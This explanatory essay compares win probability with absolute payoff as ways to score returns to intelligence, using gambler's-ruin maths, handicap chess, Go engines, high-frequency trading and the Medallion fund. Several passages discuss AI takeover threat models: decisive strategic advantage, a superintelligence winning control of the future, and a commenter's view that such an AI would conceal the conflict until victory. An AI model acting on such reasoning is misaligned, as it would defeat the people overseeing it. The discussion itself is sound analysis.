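# Win probability versus absolute payoff as measures of returns to intelligence

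## Two ways to score an advantage

Returns to intelligence are the benefits that a person, firm, state or machine gets from being more capable. Economists study them, for example, by comparing test scores with wages. People who argue about advanced AI ask the larger question of how much power a machine cleverer than any human would have. The answer depends heavily on how the advantage is measured. One way is to count how often the more capable party beats a rival. Another is to add up what that party gains in money, land, votes or output. A party can win nearly every contest but gain almost nothing, or gain enormously without moving ahead of anyone.

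Two wheat farmers have neighbouring fields. One has slightly better seed and harvests 102 tonnes to the other's 100. The difference is her capability edge, the amount by which one party is better than a rival at a task. Weather affects both fields alike, so she has the larger harvest almost every year. Her win probability, the chance that the party with the edge beats the rival in a contest with a winner and a loser, is therefore close to one. Her absolute payoff, what she gains in her own units regardless of how the neighbour does, is two tonnes of wheat. Her relative share, her part of the two farmers' total, is 102 tonnes out of 202, or 50.5%.

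Suppose the farmers bet $50 on whose harvest is heavier. The $50 is the stake, which the loser pays the winner at the end of one contest. Unlike growing wheat, the bet is a zero-sum contest, since one farmer's gain equals the other's loss. If the neighbour then gets the better seed too, both fields yield 102 tonnes. This is a spillover, meaning that part of the gain from an edge goes to others, including rivals. The first farmer still has her two extra tonnes, but her relative share has fallen to half and her win probability to 50%.

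Scholars of international relations have long argued over a similar distinction, between absolute and relative gains, because a state that cares only about its position against rivals has little reason to cooperate with them. The choice of score can even create conflict. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) points out that scoring any two-person game by relative payoffs turns it into a zero-sum game. If one player's score is a − b and the other's is b − a, the scores add up to zero, and a gain that both players share equally changes neither score.

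### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the AI debate the standard term "decisive strategic advantage". His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

How much capability an actor needs for a decisive strategic advantage depends on what everyone else has. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is self-defeating, applies the same reasoning to war. It argues that a superintelligent system would give its first owner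 a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. That threshold depends on the rival's nuclear arsenal, not on the leader's income.

Kokotajlo also separates having the advantage from using it. A faction could be able to take over the world but be too cautious or too ethical to try, or it could try and fail through bad luck. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a stricter test. It requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents, which leaves much less room for bad luck. A decisive strategic advantage in Kokotajlo's sense is something like a high probability of winning a contest for everything, and the stricter test raises that probability to practically 100%. Neither definition specifies an amount of wealth or output.

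### The gambler's ruin

An old problem in probability shows how a small edge in each round can make overall victory nearly certain. Two players, A and B, start with N units each. The loser of each round gives one unit to the winner. A wins each round with probability p and B with probability q = 1 − p, and they play until one of them has all 2N units.

*Gambler's Ruin Problem*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, solves it by looking one round ahead. Write P(i) for A's chance of ending with everything when A currently holds i units. After the next round A holds either i + 1 or i − 1, so

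P(i) = p · P(i + 1) + q · P(i − 1).

A little rearranging gives P(i + 1) − P(i) = (q/p) · (P(i) − P(i − 1)). Each further unit in A's hands therefore adds q/p times as much to A's chances as the unit before it. A player with nothing has no chance and a player with all 2N units has already won, which fixes the two ends of the ladder. Adding up the steps between them as a geometric series yields

P(i) = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^(2N)).

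With equal holdings, i = N, and the fraction reduces to

P(N) = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^N).

The formula is easier to grasp as odds. A's odds of winning the match are the odds of winning one round, p/q, raised to the power N. If p = 0.55, the odds of winning a round are 11 to 9, slightly better than even. The odds of winning the match are then about 7.4 to 1 when N is 10 and about 55 to 1 when N is 20.

| Units held by each player | A's chance of taking everything | A's average net gain, in units | Average number of rounds |
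|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.10 | 1 |
| 5 | 73% | 2.3 | 23 |
| 10 | 88% | 7.6 | 76 |
| 20 | 98% | 19.3 | 193 |

A's skill and average gain per round, 0.10 of a unit, are the same in every row. Only the length of the match differs. Christiaan Huygens published a version in 1657 with twelve points a side, in which one player scored on a throw of 11 with three dice and the other on a 14. An 11 comes up 27 ways and a 14 comes up 15 ways, so the first player wins about 64% of the throws that count and 99.9% of matches.

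An edge can also make up for a shortage of resources, at least in this game. *Notes on the Gamber's Ruin Problem* (2018) considers a player with $18 who has a 51% chance of winning each round against a player with $100. The poorer player is more likely than not to bankrupt the richer one; with even odds the chance would be 15%. The same notes also consider a challenger with $10 who plays against the richest person in the world and has 26 chances in 36 of winning each round. The challenger wins the whole fortune with a probability above 99.99%. But at one dollar a second, even an unbroken run of victories would take 31.7 years to bring in the first billion, so the full payoff may not arrive within a lifetime.

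### Changing one thing at a time

If each player again starts with ten units and p = 0.55, A has an 88% chance of taking everything, whether a unit is a matchstick or a million dollars. But A's average gain is 7.6 matchsticks in the first case and $7.6 million in the second, so we can't tell from A's win probability alone how much winning is worth.

A common argument about superintelligence is a claim about win probability. In the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* uses the chess engine Stockfish to argue that as AIs get smarter, their actions become harder to predict but where they end up becomes easier to predict. A human playing Stockfish can't foresee its moves but can foresee the result. However likely Stockfish is to win, it can gain at most one point per game. What a superintelligence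 could gain likewise depends on the contests open to it and their stakes.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people on this question because they isolate and reward strategic reasoning, whereas power in the real world comes more from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work together. He supports this mostly with examples of politicians, but concedes that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives. His argument therefore shows that a record in games cannot settle how large a machine's stakes are, but not that they must stay small.

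A's chance of winning also depends on the number of rounds. If A and B put all ten units on a single round, A's chance is 55% and the average gain is one unit. Splitting the same money into one-unit bets raises the chance to 88%. Casinos profit from this difference. Norton (2022), in *The Gambler's Ruin*, analyzes American roulette, where a bet on red wins 18 times in 38 and the house keeps on average one nineteenth of every unit bet. A gambler who wants to turn 50 units into 100 and bets them all at once fails 52.63% of the time. Betting one unit at a time, the same gambler fails 99.49% of the time, after an expected 940 bets. Norton advises anyone stuck in an unfair game to make the largest bets possible. The party with the edge wants many small contests but cannot always have them. Someone who gets only one attempt at something large is in the top row of the table, however good the long-run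 average looks.

The amount of luck in each round also affects A's chance of winning, even if A's average gain stays at 0.10 of a unit per round. Without luck, A gains exactly that amount every round, and B is certain to be broke after a hundred rounds. If one unit changes hands each round, A's chance is 88%, as before. If five units change hands and A wins 51% of the rounds, the average gain is still 0.10 of a unit, but ten units cover only two bets, and A's chance falls to 52%.

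For the same reason, saying that one player is "10% better" than another does not determine the odds between them. In the fictional dialogue *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a chess player named Mr. Humman thinks a more experienced rival may be only 10% better than he is at forking two pieces with a knight, and so he doubts that the odds against him are close to three to one. He declines when a young woman invites him to bet on the match. Converting an edge in technique into odds requires a model of how much luck the game involves and how many chances it gives players to use their skill. Chess has such a model in the Elo formula, which converts a rating gap into an expected score.

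In the games so far, A could gain only what B lost. In the last variation, both start with 10 units and A's skill creates a tenth of a new unit in each of a hundred rounds, with no luck involved. If A keeps all the new wealth, A ends with 20 units and B still has 10. If half of it goes to B, they end with 15 each, and A's share of the total is still half. If B gets 60% of it, A ends with 14 and B with 16, so A is 40% richer than at the start but has less than B. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, the inventor of the high-pressure steam engine, who died in poverty while Britain, which had many people like him, went on to outcompete much of the world.

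### Two economies that grow together

Suppose two countries each produce goods worth $1 trillion a year, and both grow a thousandfold, to $1,000 trillion. The absolute payoff is far larger than any in economic history. But each country's share of their combined output is still one half, and if their armies grew in step with their output, neither is any closer to being able to conquer the other.

The result does not depend on an equal start. If one country begins at $2 trillion and the other at $1 trillion, the same growth widens the gap between them from $1 trillion to $1,000 trillion and leaves the leader with two thirds of the total, as before. Kokotajlo has an analogy for a lead of this kind. Two identical cars accelerate up a ramp onto a highway, one of them three seconds behind the other. The distance between them increases all the way up, and the second car is still three seconds behind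 at the top. He wrote it to correct an error of his own: in an earlier argument about AI he had treated a lead in ideas and a lead in time as one quantity. (In models where growth is faster than exponential, a fixed lead in time does turn into a rising share.)

The result is different when only one side grows, but it still depends heavily on where that side started. In 2014 an online reading group on Bostrom's book discussed the suggestion that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. In the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that such an increase would still leave the team with a modest fraction of total output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant thought the requirement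 too strong, since a project need not outweigh the whole economy if it can outweigh the part that matters, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. The objection is fair, and it changes the total of which the project needs a large share. Christiano also described a route to dominance that needs hardly any growth. If AI research abruptly became far more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

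Whether growth changes each side's share therefore has to be established case by case. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, simulates two competing economies with artificial general intelligence and finds both outcomes across its range of assumptions. In some runs, technology diffuses and the follower catches up. In others, deployment and reinvestment reinforce each other until a modest early lead becomes extreme dominance. Because the simulations rely on simplifying assumptions, including that machines can perfectly replace human labour, they show which outcomes are possible but not how likely each one is.

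People have used chess engines, trading firms, forecasters, political campaigns, gifted individuals, armies and states racing to build advanced AI as evidence of how much can be gained from superior intelligence. To compare these cases, we need to know how large the edge was, how often the side with the edge won, what it gained and from whom, and whether the loser could recover. In the gambler's ruin, the loser can't recover, because the rules keep both players at the table and end the game for good when one has nothing left. Much of the effect of a 55% edge comes from those two rules. A chess player who loses can start a new game. If A's opponent had an outside income of a tenth of a unit per round, he would replace, on average, everything A takes, and if he could leave the table after five losses, he would keep at least half of what he brought.

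## Chess and Go: how often skill wins and how much material it can replace

Under the Elo formula, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. Two players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. The higher-rated player's expected score is 0.76 with a lead of 200 rating points, 0.91 with a lead of 400 and 0.99 with a lead of 800. Each additional 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

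An expected score is not quite a win probability, because games can be drawn. A player can average 0.76 by winning 76 games in a hundred and losing 24, or by winning 52 and drawing 48. The difference matters most among the strongest players. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts the engine Stockfish's rating at about 3,700, more than 800 points above the highest any human has reached. At that rating, Stockfish would be expected to score about 100 points for every point scored by Magnus Carlsen at his peak, but Carlsen's point would almost certainly come from two draws, and he might never win a game.

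Ratings summarise only results. A player's rating rises when they score better than the formula predicted and falls when they score worse. A win counts as one point whether it comes in the first round of a weekend tournament or decides the world championship.

A rating is also an average over the positions that players reach. The same post on Stockfish shows a "fortress", a position where White has extra pieces but can't break through. A human quickly sees that the game is a draw, while Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White. Such positions are rare enough that this error hardly affects Stockfish's results. The post concludes that an AI could likewise win a fight for control of the future without being better than people at everything. This is a fair inference about win probability, as long as the AI's opponents can't steer the fight towards its weaknesses.

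### Twice as many positions

Chess programs choose a move by examining the positions that could follow, so an experimenter can make one copy of a program stronger than another by letting it examine more positions. Kai Laskos did this in 2013 with Houdini 3, one of the best programs of the time, and posted the results on TalkChess, a chess software forum, under the title *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*. In each of thirteen matches, one copy of Houdini played another that could examine only half as many positions per move. The first match was 4,000 positions against 2,000, and Laskos doubled both numbers for each match after that. The fastest matches had 5,000 games each and the slowest had about 1,000.

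| Positions examined per move | Stronger copy won | Drawn | Weaker copy won | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 against 2,000 | 77% | 16% | 7% | 303 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | 57% | 33% | 10% | 179 |
| 1 million against 500,000 | 40% | 51% | 8% | 115 |
| 4 million against 2 million | 31% | 61% | 9% | 79 |
| 16 million against 8 million | 26% | 67% | 7% | 68 |

Doubling the search added 303 points at the start of the series and 68 at the end. The weaker copy won between 7% and 10% of the games in all thirteen matches, and did not win more often as the gain shrank. Instead, games the stronger copy would once have won became draws. Excluding draws, the stronger copy's share of wins fell from 92% to roughly 80% and then levelled off.

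This is an example of saturation, the point at which further skill barely changes a score because the score is near its limit. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a player can win only after the opponent makes a mistake that turns a draw into a loss. When both copies of Houdini search deeply, such mistakes become rare, and the better copy has fewer chances to win. The limit would be half a point per game against a perfect opponent, and it is one point against a weak one. A player who is 800 rating points ahead and gains another 400 raises the expected score only from 0.990 to 0.999.

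Laskos estimated the rating of perfect play by fitting a curve to the thirteen gains and extending it to infinitely many doublings. The result was about 4,810, which is 1,640 points above Houdini 3. The estimate is fragile, and had been 4,877 after eleven doublings. Another forum member added up the gains from a simpler rule of thumb that Laskos had proposed and got less than 4,600, but Laskos replied that the rule breaks down at extreme values. The engine programmer Uri Blass objected that counting so many small steps near the top might inflate the total.

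The series is also a limited measure of returns to intelligence because both copies evaluated positions in the same way and differed only in how much they searched. It shows what a program gains by searching longer, which may be much less than it would gain by evaluating positions more accurately.

### Playing without a rook

Chess players have long evened out games between unequal opponents by having the stronger player start with a piece missing. The handicap at which the two sides score equally measures the skill difference in pieces. This measure remains useful even when the stronger player would win almost every game without a handicap. If a champion would beat one amateur in 999 games out of 1,000 and another in 99,999 out of 100,000, nobody will play enough games to tell the two amateurs apart by their scores. But the champion may have to give up one more piece against the weaker amateur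 to make the game even.

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, used this method to find out how large a material advantage an amateur needs against Stockfish 14. Under the Elo formula, a player with titotal's rating of roughly 1,100 has about one chance in 1.3 million against the engine in a normal game. titotal used Lichess's board editor to remove pieces from Stockfish's side, then played the engine at the site's highest level, with one second of calculation per move.

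With an extra queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. With two extra bishops, titotal won two games and lost two. With an extra rook, titotal lost about twenty games in a row before drawing one, and took about thirty more to get a first win, a success rate of about 2%. With an extra knight, titotal played a few games and lost them all.

titotal's method was to avoid blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three, each side starts with 39 points. Without its queen, Stockfish has 30. If both sides then lose all their bishops and knights, the score is 27 to 18, and titotal's lead has grown from 30% to 50%. An extra rook is harder to use because rooks start in the corners and usually come into play late. Until then titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and by the time the rook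 got out, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

The percentages are rough. Two wins in four games are compatible with a true win rate from about 7% to 93%, and the rook series ended as soon as titotal won. All the games come from one player, who was getting practice along the way. Stockfish is also an imperfect test, because its developers built it for even games, so it looks for the best move against strong replies. titotal suspected that a human grandmaster might do better without a rook by setting traps that a particular opponent was likely to fall into.

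How many rating points an extra piece is worth also depends on the skill of the player who receives it. The American grandmaster Larry Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), 600 to a player rated around 1,800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Extra material makes up for a lack of skill only if the player is skilled enough to keep it, and a child given an extra queen will often lose it.

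### Leela against the grandmasters

In Laskos's thread, a forum member asked how much material a perfect engine could give up and still convincingly beat a grandmaster rated 2,800. Laskos answered that it could not give up even a knight, and guessed that a handicap of two unimportant pawns would balance the match. Games since 2024 have shown that this estimate was far too low, at least for fast chess.

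The engine in those games is Leela Chess Zero, which is open-source and learned chess by playing against itself. In March 2024, its ordinary version started without one of its knights against the Czech grandmaster David Navara and lost. The Vietnamese newspaper VnExpress reported in *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* that a version adapted for handicap games then beat the American grandmaster Awonder Liang with the same handicap. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports the results against Leela of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess.

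| Date | Opponent | Leela's handicap | Opponent's time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Rapid and blitz | 3–7 |
| 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Rapid and blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 3.5–4.5 |
| By July 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
| July 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
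| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem, mostly young | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |

Leela's handicap versions choose moves that are objectively worse but work better against an opponent who will sooner or later overlook something. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler, writing about the Navara match, explained that keeping up the tension matters much more at odds, even if it means giving away another pawn or two. The versions also avoid trades, for the same reason that titotal sought them. As Kaufman put it, being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4.

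Giving the humans more time reduces Leela's advantage. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) announced the match as the first knight-odds exhibition at a classical time limit. Benjamin, who was 60 and well past his peak, had an hour for each game, while Leela moved almost instantly. VnExpress reported that he won the first two games by locking the pawns together, creating positions that engines have long handled badly, and later took draws while ahead in material to protect his match lead.

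The Jerusalem event gives a larger sample of 31 slow games at rook odds, which Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares with 59 blitz games in which Leela gave a rook to members of the world's top 50. Leela won 39 of the blitz games and lost nine, against opponents with an average rating of 2,714. In Jerusalem it won 18 and lost five, but its opponents' average rating was 2,166. Leela performed about 600 Elo points worse in the slow games. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* estimates that with plenty of time, an international master rated about 2,400 would break even with an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600 would break even with an extra knight. Humans still had to play very well to win. Stockfish rated every human winner's accuracy at 97% or more, and some players lost with 92%.

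The largest handicap in the table comes from a public challenge described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela, running on a home computer, gave up its queen for a knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slowest time limit he allowed. Only Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2,700, came out ahead, and he had a losing record on his first day. The next best player scored 25 to 32. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, which helps explain why one extra second per move made a noticeable difference.

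These results change how we should read titotal's experiment, which used Stockfish, an engine that wasn't designed to play without its queen. An amateur rated 1,100 beat it nine times out of ten with an extra queen. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a human needs to be close to international master strength to break even with its queen-odds version in blitz. Kaufman reported in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that Levy Rozman, who holds that title, won a five-game match against it by only 3 to 2. The different time limits can't account for most of this gap of well over a thousand rating points.

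### Winning at Go, and winning by more

In chess, the pieces left on the board at the end don't affect the score. A player who gives checkmate with a single rook gets the same point as one who still has a queen and both rooks. In Go, players compete for territory on a board with 361 intersections and count their scores at the end, so a player can win by half a point or by fifty. This margin is the closest thing in either game to an absolute payoff, although a win counts the same whatever the margin.

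Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained AlphaGo, which beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4 to 1 in 2016, to ignore the margin of victory. AlphaGo played many games against versions of itself. Each win counted as +1 and each loss as −1, regardless of the score, and the training made moves that led to wins more likely. A second neural network learned to predict from a position which side would win. According to Ismail's *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (2022), the later programs AlphaGo Zero and Leela Chess Zero also choose the move with the highest probability of winning, and they treat a draw as half a win.

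Suppose one move gives a 99% chance of winning by half a point, and another gives a 95% chance of winning by thirty. A program with AlphaGo's objective plays the safer move and gives up the larger margin. AlphaGo often made such moves once it was ahead, and human commentators at first took some of them for mistakes.

KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu introduced in 2019, also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each part of the board, so it can learn more from a finished game than it would from the result alone. When KataGo chooses a move, it maximises the value of winning plus a smaller bonus for the score. The bonus levels off as the margin grows, so KataGo won't put a won game at much risk for a few more points. The score also helps when a program is far ahead or has given its opponent a large handicap. Nearly every move then has a win probability close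 to one or close to zero, but the expected score still distinguishes good moves from bad ones.

Two programs can therefore have identical records against the same opponents but finish with very different amounts of territory. We would have to look at the scores, or know what each program was trying to maximise, to find out how much the winner took. Neither program can take more than the board's 361 points, however skilled it is.

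### Arguments that start from chess

In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a page in the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use handicap chess to explain what they mean by intelligence. They tell the reader to expect to lose to Magnus Carlsen, and probably to lose even with an extra rook, unless the reader is a chess master. They say one way to understand "smarter at chess" is as the ability to win with fewer resources. They also argue that someone much weaker than Carlsen can't find his mistakes, and should doubt their own analysis if one of his moves looks bad. For the same reason, they say, people should not count on finding a winning move against a superintelligence that would prefer them gone.

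Odds games support the claim about chess, perhaps with a small correction. Laskos estimated that a player rated 2,700 can give a rook to one rated 1,800. At that rate, Carlsen would break even with a strong amateur a little below master level. Extending this to superintelligence is harder, because knowing how much skill makes up for a missing rook lets us predict the winner only if we also know how many pieces each side has. In chess, the rules and the agreed handicap settle that in advance. A newly built AI would start with whatever computers, money and human helpers it could get, and chess results are no evidence of how much that would be.

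titotal draws the opposite lesson. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity's position against a superhuman AI to that of an amateur facing a grandmaster, and argued that there was no point in going into the details of a fight one can't expect to win. titotal replied that an amateur can beat even Stockfish, given an extra queen. If people discovered a rogue AI early, while it still depended on them for electricity and computers, their advantage in resources might be overwhelming. A weaker AI that people could control, and that had far more resources behind it, might also defeat a cleverer one.

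titotal is right that some amount of material beats any amount of skill. No engine can win with a bare king. But the amount isn't a fixed property of chess. The rules didn't change between the Navara match and the Nakamura matches, and in little more than a year Leela went from losing when it gave a knight in fast games to winning when it gave a rook. Someone who had used titotal's results to decide how much material was safe would have badly underestimated what Leela could do. titotal allows for some of this, conceding that a 30% advantage in numbers would be nowhere near enough in a real conflict, where secrecy, new technology and defections would all help the more intelligent side.

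A commenter under the essay went further and argued that a superintelligence would not let people find out about the fight until it had secured victory. In chess, by contrast, both players see the whole board and know the game has begun. titotal's conclusion depends on people noticing in time, so the disagreement with Miles is largely about who would control the resources when the conflict started, and playing chess can't settle that.

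In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern uses chess to argue that small differences in performance can have large consequences. He is replying to people who think that AI can't be very powerful because many problems become disproportionately harder as they grow, so even a much better machine would solve only slightly larger ones. Gwern points out that a racehorse wins by a fraction of a second, and that a chess player who is slightly better at picking each move is almost certain to win the game.

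Gwern's example compares the engine Komodo, rated 3,358 in 2016, with Carlsen at 2,882. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94. Gwern treats this as a 94% chance of winning each game and calculates that Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Some of Carlsen's points would come from draws, so Komodo would win fewer than 94% of the games but would be even more likely to win the match. For example, if it won 88% of its games and drew the rest, its expected score would still be 0.94, and it would fail to win the match only about once in 40,000 attempts. As in the gambler's ruin, playing a series of games magnifies a small edge.

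How much it magnifies the edge depends on how many mistakes the opponent makes. If we apply the same reasoning to Laskos's figures, a copy of Houdini with twice its opponent's search budget wins about 98% of five-game matches when it examines 4,000 positions against 2,000. When it examines 16 million against 8 million, it wins only about 65%, and a quarter of the matches are tied.

A longer match raises the stronger player's chance of winning, but the size of the prize limits how much that is worth. If Komodo and Carlsen played for a winner-take-all prize of $1 million, then on Gwern's figures replacing a single game with a five-game match would raise Komodo's average winnings from $940,000 to $998,000. The organisers decide how large the prize is. Similarly, a horse that wins by a nose earns far more than the runner-up because of how the racecourse divides the money.

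Gwern also argues that advantages can compound, as money does at interest, when the gains from one period become the resources for the next. This doesn't happen in ordinary chess, because every game starts with equal material. Suppose the winner of each game could start the next one with an extra knight, which Kaufman estimates is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master. Two equally good players of that strength would have even chances in the first game, but its winner would have an expected score of 0.997 in the second and would go on to win almost every game after that, despite being no better at chess.

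## Financial markets: races won by microseconds and fortunes made on near-even bets

Traders, unlike chess players, can stake their winnings on the next contest. Good judgement in financial markets turns directly into money, so an edge should compound there if it does anywhere. Yet the firms with the best records have run into limits. High-frequency trading firms compete to react a few millionths of a second faster than each other, for prizes that average about £2. The hedge fund Medallion made a fortune while winning barely more than half its bets, according to one of its managers, but that fortune is tiny compared with the world's wealth.

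### Racing for two pounds

When the price of a US share-index future jumps in Chicago, offers to buy or sell related assets at the old prices remain on exchanges around the world until their owners cancel them. Fast trading firms try to take these stale offers before the owners can withdraw them, which economists call latency arbitrage. Everyone in the race has seen the same public information and knows how to respond, so the outcome depends almost entirely on speed.

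An exchange's ordinary records leave out failed attempts, so it is hard to tell from them whether a race took place. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses message data from the London Stock Exchange, which include every order that firms sent and every reply from the exchange, including those sent when a firm was too late. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to get the data, which contain about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015 and cover the 350 largest listed companies.

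Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants acted at the same time on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market. At least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail, and they could not all be trying to cancel. "The same time" is hard to define when clocks measure fractions of a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so the second message had to arrive too soon for its sender to be reacting to the first. The researchers set this limit by adding the time the exchange took to answer the first message, typically about 150 microseconds, to the 29 microseconds that the fastest firms needed to respond, and capped the total at 500 microseconds.

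By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Together they lasted 0.043 seconds a day, but races accounted for about 22% of FTSE 100 trading volume. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than the loser's but won because it happened to pass through the exchange's computers faster.

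Six firms won 82% of the races, but one of the same six was the first loser in 87%. The most successful firm won 21% of FTSE 100 races and was the first loser in 18%. The next won 18% and was the first loser in 27%. The fastest firms therefore had win probabilities not far from even against each other, while slower firms hardly ever won.

The average race was worth about £2, and nine races in ten were worth £7 or less. If the most successful firm's races were worth the average, its share of the roughly 54,000 FTSE 100 races each day would have brought in about £22,000 a day before equipment and staff costs. All UK races together were worth about £60 million a year. "Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" extends the London results to other stock exchanges and estimates a worldwide total of about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how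 a race is defined. The worldwide figure is rough because it assumes other countries' markets work like London's.

These sums come mostly from other traders. Participants outside the top six took about 20% of the volume traded in races but had made the offers behind 58% of it. Aquilina and colleagues compare the cost to a tax of 0.42 basis points on all trading, or 42 pence on every £10,000. An ordinary saver would not notice a charge that small, but it adds up to enough that a few firms spend heavily on microwave links and on property next to exchanges.

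The firms' spending on speed does not enlarge the prize. If all the leading firms halved their reaction times, each race would finish sooner, but the same stale offers would be available and each firm would win as often as before. The prize exists because exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival, so one firm is first even if all are equally fast. An exchange could instead collect orders for a brief interval and match them together. A firm could then keep its whole lead in speed but earn nothing from it. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races in this way would cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

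### Right slightly more than half the time

Medallion belongs to Renaissance Technologies, the firm of the mathematician and former code breaker Jim Simons, and trades on patterns that algorithms find in prices. Its returns averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. Bradford Cornell, the professor in the headline, wrote a short paper on the fund, "Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?", and said he had never seen anything like it in the thousands of papers he had read on investment performance. Fortune (2024) reported that the fund's returns through 2023 were more than four times those of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies.

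The journalist Gregory Zuckerman made the annual figures public in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). They are hard to verify. A reviewer for AIER, an American economic research institute, pointed out that Medallion has been closed to outside investors since 2005 and that only regulators and auditors have had access to the books.

In *The Man Who Solved the Market*, Zuckerman also reports that Robert Mercer, later the firm's co-chief executive, told a friend, "We're right 50.75 percent of the time," and added that "you can make billions that way." The figure is unaudited, and Medallion's trades vary in size and in how much they win or lose, but we can work out what such an edge would be worth in a simple case.

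Suppose that every bet wins or loses one unit and that the result of one bet has no influence on the others. The average gain per bet is 0.5075 − 0.4925 = 0.015 units. After n bets the average total is 0.015n. Luck spreads the actual total around this average with a standard deviation of about √n, so the average gain is 0.015n/√n, or 0.015√n, standard deviations above zero. The chance of having made a profit is therefore about

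Φ(0.015√n),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than x standard deviations above its average. The figures below count an exact tie as half a profit.

| Number of bets | Average gain, in units | Standard deviation, in units | Chance of a profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 10 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 32 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 150 | 100 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 1,500 | 316 | 99.9999% |

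Making a hundred times as many bets multiplies the average gain by a hundred, but multiplies the typical random variation in the total by only ten. Repetition therefore turns a small edge into a near-certain win, as in the gambler's ruin. A researcher at the Tax Policy Center told a US Senate subcommittee that the Renaissance funds made more than 100,000 trades a day. If every trade were an independent bet of this kind, the funds would lose money on about one day in a million.

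Real trades are less independent than that. If they come in groups of a hundred that win or lose together because they depend on the same news, 10,000 trades amount to only a hundred independent bets, and the chance of a profit is 56%. Even much weaker correlations matter when the number of bets is large. If the correlation between any two bets is r, the chance of a profit cannot exceed about Φ(0.015/√r), however many bets the fund makes. With r at one ten-thousandth, far too low to notice in any one pair of trades, the limit is 93%. A fund with Mercer's hit rate therefore also has to be good at finding bets that are nearly uncorrelated.

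Near-certainty also raises profits by making it easier to borrow. Zuckerman, as quoted in The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, thinks people overlook how much Medallion gained from the ample, cheap borrowing that its consistent returns made possible. A fund that reliably earns 10% on its investments and borrows five dollars for each of its own earns 60% on its own money before interest. A fund with the same average return but large swings could not safely borrow that much, since a fall of one sixth in its investments would wipe out all of its own money.

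### Why Medallion did not buy the world

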